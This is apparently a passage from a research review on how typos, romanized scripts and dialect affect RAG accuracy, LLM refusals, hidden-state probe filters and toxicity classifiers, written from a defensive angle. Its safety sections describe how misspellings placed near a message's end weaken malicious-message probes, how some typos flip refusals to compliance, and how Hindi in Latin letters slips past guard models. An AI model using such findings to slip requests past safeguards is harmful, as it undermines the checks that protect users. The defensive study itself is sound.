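HyDE and simple correction did almost as badly when every question was clean, so typos can't be the main reason for their poor results. The researchers nevertheless attribute HyDE's poor results to models misunderstanding the misspelled questions and making the errors worse. With simple correction, the small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, may have changed questions that needed no correction, a tendency the researchers also mention. Bing's spell-checker did well, which suggests that correcting first can work well if the corrector leaves good queries alone.

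### Whether a stronger model can make up for a failed search

If retrieval misses the right passage, the generator can still answer from memory or search again with different words. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which the model decides when to search. In one version, the model also writes its own search queries, so it can correct the user's spelling.

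On questions that require facts from more than one document, spelling errors lowered the accuracy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, from 63.4% to 50.6% with keyword search and from 59.2% to 45.8% with Contriever. Spelling errors also made models overconfident, so they skipped a search they needed in up to 9.4% of cases.

Jang and colleagues conclude that larger models score higher but are not correspondingly more robust. In their results with Contriever on these questions, however, the larger model lost a smaller share of its score. When the models wrote their own searches, QwQ-32B lost 23% and Llama 3.1 8B lost 51%, falling from 20.2% to 9.8%. With the other method, which starts a search when the model seems uncertain, they lost 21% and 39% respectively. The two models come from different families, so size may not explain the difference, and neither is close to the strongest models now available.

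## Misspelled input, safety behaviour and toxicity filters

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many also use a filter, a separate program that checks the user's message or the model's reply. Either safeguard could be less reliable when a request is misspelled, even if the model understands it.

One likely reason is that common misspellings appear many times in pretraining data, while the later refusal training uses far fewer examples and so covers fewer spellings. Filters are often smaller models with less general knowledge of language. The simplest filter is a word list, which misses any spelling not on it. Some people misspell words deliberately to evade safeguards, which is a separate problem.

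### Refusals that change with the spelling

In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) gave several open models harmful requests with realistic changes such as typos and rewording. The changes made the models' behaviour less stable but not always less safe, since some unsafe replies turned into refusals.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) counted such changes in three small models. They used 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test of refusals, and 50 harmless prompts. Each model answered a clean version of each prompt, one with about three small errors, and one with typos in about half of the words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the model had understood the altered prompt as the same request, and whether its replies to the clean and altered prompts were substantively the same. The table shows the results for harmful requests.

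| Model | Light errors: understood | Light errors: same reply | Heavy typos: understood | Heavy typos: same reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 82% | 98% | 63% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98% | 88% | 92% | 76% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96% | 86% | 86% | 63% |

Llama interpreted nearly all the requests with heavy typos correctly, but more than a third of its replies changed. Many of those changes may be unrelated to safety, because its replies to harmless prompts changed even more often, in half of the cases.

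Switches between refusing and complying are a better measure. They occurred in 27 of 294 pairs of replies to harmful requests (9%), with 12 towards refusal and 15 towards compliance. If each switch were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 70% of the time, so the result doesn't show that typos make these models less safe overall. Similarly, typos changed medical advice without clearly pushing it towards less care.

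Most of the switches came from heavy typos. David and colleagues give rates of 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen, and describe these as changes towards compliance. But with 49 requests per model, the rates amount to about 22 switches, and only 15 switches were towards compliance, so some of the 22 must have been towards refusal. If the 22 include every switch under heavy typos, light errors caused only about five switches in 147 pairs.

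Refusals can also change when the prompt stays the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that 18% to 28% of harmful prompts received both refusals and compliant answers when only the random settings differed. David and colleagues turned this randomness off, but Hu and colleagues found that answers can still flip. Without a repeat run on the clean requests, we can't tell how many of the 27 switches typos caused.

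Noise may also make models too cautious. *PARSE* (Lacalamita, 2026) found that typos and dialect rewrites made three models' judgements about privacy more restrictive. In tests described earlier, models refused some rearranged maths problems and informal posts, but the problems looked nothing like ordinary typing, and some of the posts had offensive content. None of these tests measured how often typos alone make a model refuse a harmless request.

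### Filters that read a model's hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that reads the hidden states of the main model. The simplest kind calculates

score = w · h + b,

where h is the hidden state at one position and training sets w and b. The probe flags a message if the score exceeds a threshold. This is cheap because the main model has already processed the message.

David and colleagues at the security company Zenity trained such a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with 168,440 messages from 29 collections. The probe read the hidden state at the last token of the user's message. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless messages, it caught 97.4% of malicious ones. About three small errors per message lowered this to 85.4%.

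The errors affected the probe so much because several of them were at the end of the message, close to the position that the probe read. A single typo turned the hidden state at its own position by 43° to 56° on average, while the final hidden states of two different prompts were only about 35° apart. Ten tokens later, the effect had fallen below 15% of its original size. With typos in half of the words, the probe lost only 6.9 points, so position seems to have mattered more than the number of errors.

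The next table shows how many percentage points several kinds of probe lost.

| Probe | Light errors | Heavy typos |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Reads the last token, trained with typos | 3.7 | – |
| Averages over the whole message | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Gives more weight to some tokens (attention) | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Reads the end of an added text | 0.6 | – |

The last method adds about 30 tokens of fixed text after the user's message and removes them before the model replies. The probe reads the end of this text, where the effect of any typo has mostly faded. The averaging probe works well with a few errors but poorly with many, because it can't give the damaged tokens less weight.

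These results come from messages similar to the training data. David and colleagues also tested probes on collections left out of their training. Across seven such tests, the basic probe caught 38.9% of clean malicious messages, and the version with added text caught 47.2%. Light errors lowered these figures by 3.5 and 4.5 points, so the added text no longer reduced the loss from typos. Unfamiliar kinds of malicious message were a much larger problem for these probes than misspelling.

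### Abuse in an unexpected spelling

Toxicity filters are meant to detect abusive posts and comments, but they can miss abuse or flag harmless text. A change that reduces one error often increases the other. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both errors for five filters in eleven languages. The filters were a word list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

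The hateful test statements had no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The harmless ones resembled hate speech, for example by quoting it to condemn it. Both sets were therefore harder to classify than ordinary posts. The table shows results for English and for Hindi in Latin letters.

| Filter | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Hindi: harmless flagged | Hindi: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
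| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 57.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3% | 15.0% | 22.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% | 8.6% | 19.9% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 60.7% | 0.7% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The word list contained Hindi words only in Devanagari, the native script, so it matched no Hindi written in Latin letters. It would have missed even openly abusive words, so measuring only false flags would wrongly suggest that it treated Hindi speakers best.

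The guard models also missed far more hate in Hindi than in English. Their developers relied heavily on machine translations of English safety data, which probably contain little Hindi in Latin letters. The toxicity classifier missed much less, but partly because it flagged most Hindi statements, whether hateful (81%) or harmless (58%).

The test had no Devanagari version of the Hindi statements, so it can't separate the effect of spelling from that of language. Qwen3Guard 8B also missed 63% of the hateful Arabic statements, which were in Arabic script. Khullar and colleagues tested health messages in both scripts, so their results are cleaner evidence that Latin letters can lower accuracy, though they don't cover abuse. Sabadin and colleagues also didn't compare statements with and without typos, so their results don't show how often an ordinary typo hides abuse.

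### Harmless dialect flagged as abuse

Filters can mistake the grammar and vocabulary of African American English for signs of abuse. The best-known evidence is a 2019 study by Sap and others. As Sabadin and colleagues summarize it, features of the dialect correlated with "toxic" labels in widely used training data, and models trained on that data learned the same association. The models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Human annotators labelled fewer tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect the writer probably used.

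The problem therefore came partly from the human labels. If annotators wrongly labelled tweets in the dialect as toxic, a filter trained on those labels could learn to flag the dialect even if it processed every word correctly.

Later filters have shown a similar bias. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model, and found that it scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic on average as standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". These ratios don't show how many posts a site would wrongly flag, because that also depends on the site's threshold. If a post in standard American English scored 0.05 and one in African American English scored 0.09, a site with a threshold of 0.5 would flag neither, while a site with a threshold of 0.07 would flag only the second.

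False flags can also affect the training of later models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which automated quality and toxicity filters disproportionately removed African American English from training data. The dialect made up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. A model trained on the filtered data has fewer harmless examples of the dialect to learn from.

Many tests probably understate the problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that most benchmarks produce the dialect by converting standard English with rules or a language model, and that this artificial version has smaller effects than real speech or writing does.

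Commercial filters often flag harmless short posts. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perspective in 2024. On a collection of short posts, they flagged between 41% and 77% of the harmless ones. On a collection of longer comments, they flagged between 3% and 58%. Perspective's rate was 42.3% on the short posts and 3.3% on the longer comments. Longer comments may help because they give more context, but the two collections also differed in content. These figures cover harmless posts of all kinds and don't isolate the effect of dialect or slang.

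### Whether stronger filters close the gap

If filters fail because their language ability is limited, better language models should make better filters. Sabadin and colleagues' results support this for most of the languages they tested. They evaluated each guard model by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen hateful statement a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The last row shows native speakers' accuracy on the same statements, on a comparable scale.

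| Judge | Average of nine languages | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The larger models did much better in nine languages, including English, but no better in Hindi typed in Latin letters. PolyGuard's training covered both Hindi and Arabic, so including a language in training isn't enough. The native speakers' scores show that the statements themselves were clear.

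The comparison may be unfair to the guard models, because their developers designed them to check requests to chatbots. All three researchers also have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops filters that judge what a message does instead of its wording. They therefore have a commercial interest in arguing for such filters, although they tested none of Tuteliq's products.

Another approach is to train a filter to give a text the same rating however it is worded. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) studied six guard models that rate the safety of chatbot replies. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, low enough to count as unsafe.

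They generated several rewordings of each reply and trained the filter to reduce

loss = (1/n) × sum of |score of each rewording − target|,

where n is the number of rewordings. The choice of target matters. If four rewordings score 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.9, their average is 0.41, pulled up by a single high score. Training towards such averages made the filters call more text safe and lowered their accuracy. Pinneri and Louizos therefore used a lower target when a few scores were unusually high, which would be about 0.24 here, and a higher one when a few were unusually low.

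On ordinary rewordings, this cut the rate of changed verdicts for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard from 44.5% to 24.7%, and raised its accuracy on a separate test from 72.5% to 74.5%. The results were less encouraging for replies reworded in styles absent from the training, such as legal language and pirate talk. The next table shows how often at least one such rewording reversed a confident verdict.

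| Filter | Safe to unsafe: before | Safe to unsafe: after | Unsafe to safe: before | Unsafe to safe: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | 6.5% | 10.0% | 58.3% | 37.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 18.9% | 26.9% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

On text in unfamiliar styles, both filters missed less unsafe text after training but wrongly flagged more safe text. Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the benefits of training extend to new styles, but for these two filters, only the reduction in missed unsafe text did. They didn't test typos or real dialects. Before this training, ordinary rewording made the filters reverse fewer than 0.3% of their confident "safe" verdicts, so unusual style alone made false flags far more common.

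Stronger chatbots might also refuse more consistently, but David and colleagues tested only models with at most about 8 billion parameters. The strongest current models read typos much better than models of that size, which could help them recognize a harmful request but would also help them answer one that a weaker model couldn't read. Their accuracy on misspelled maths problems doesn't show which effect is larger.
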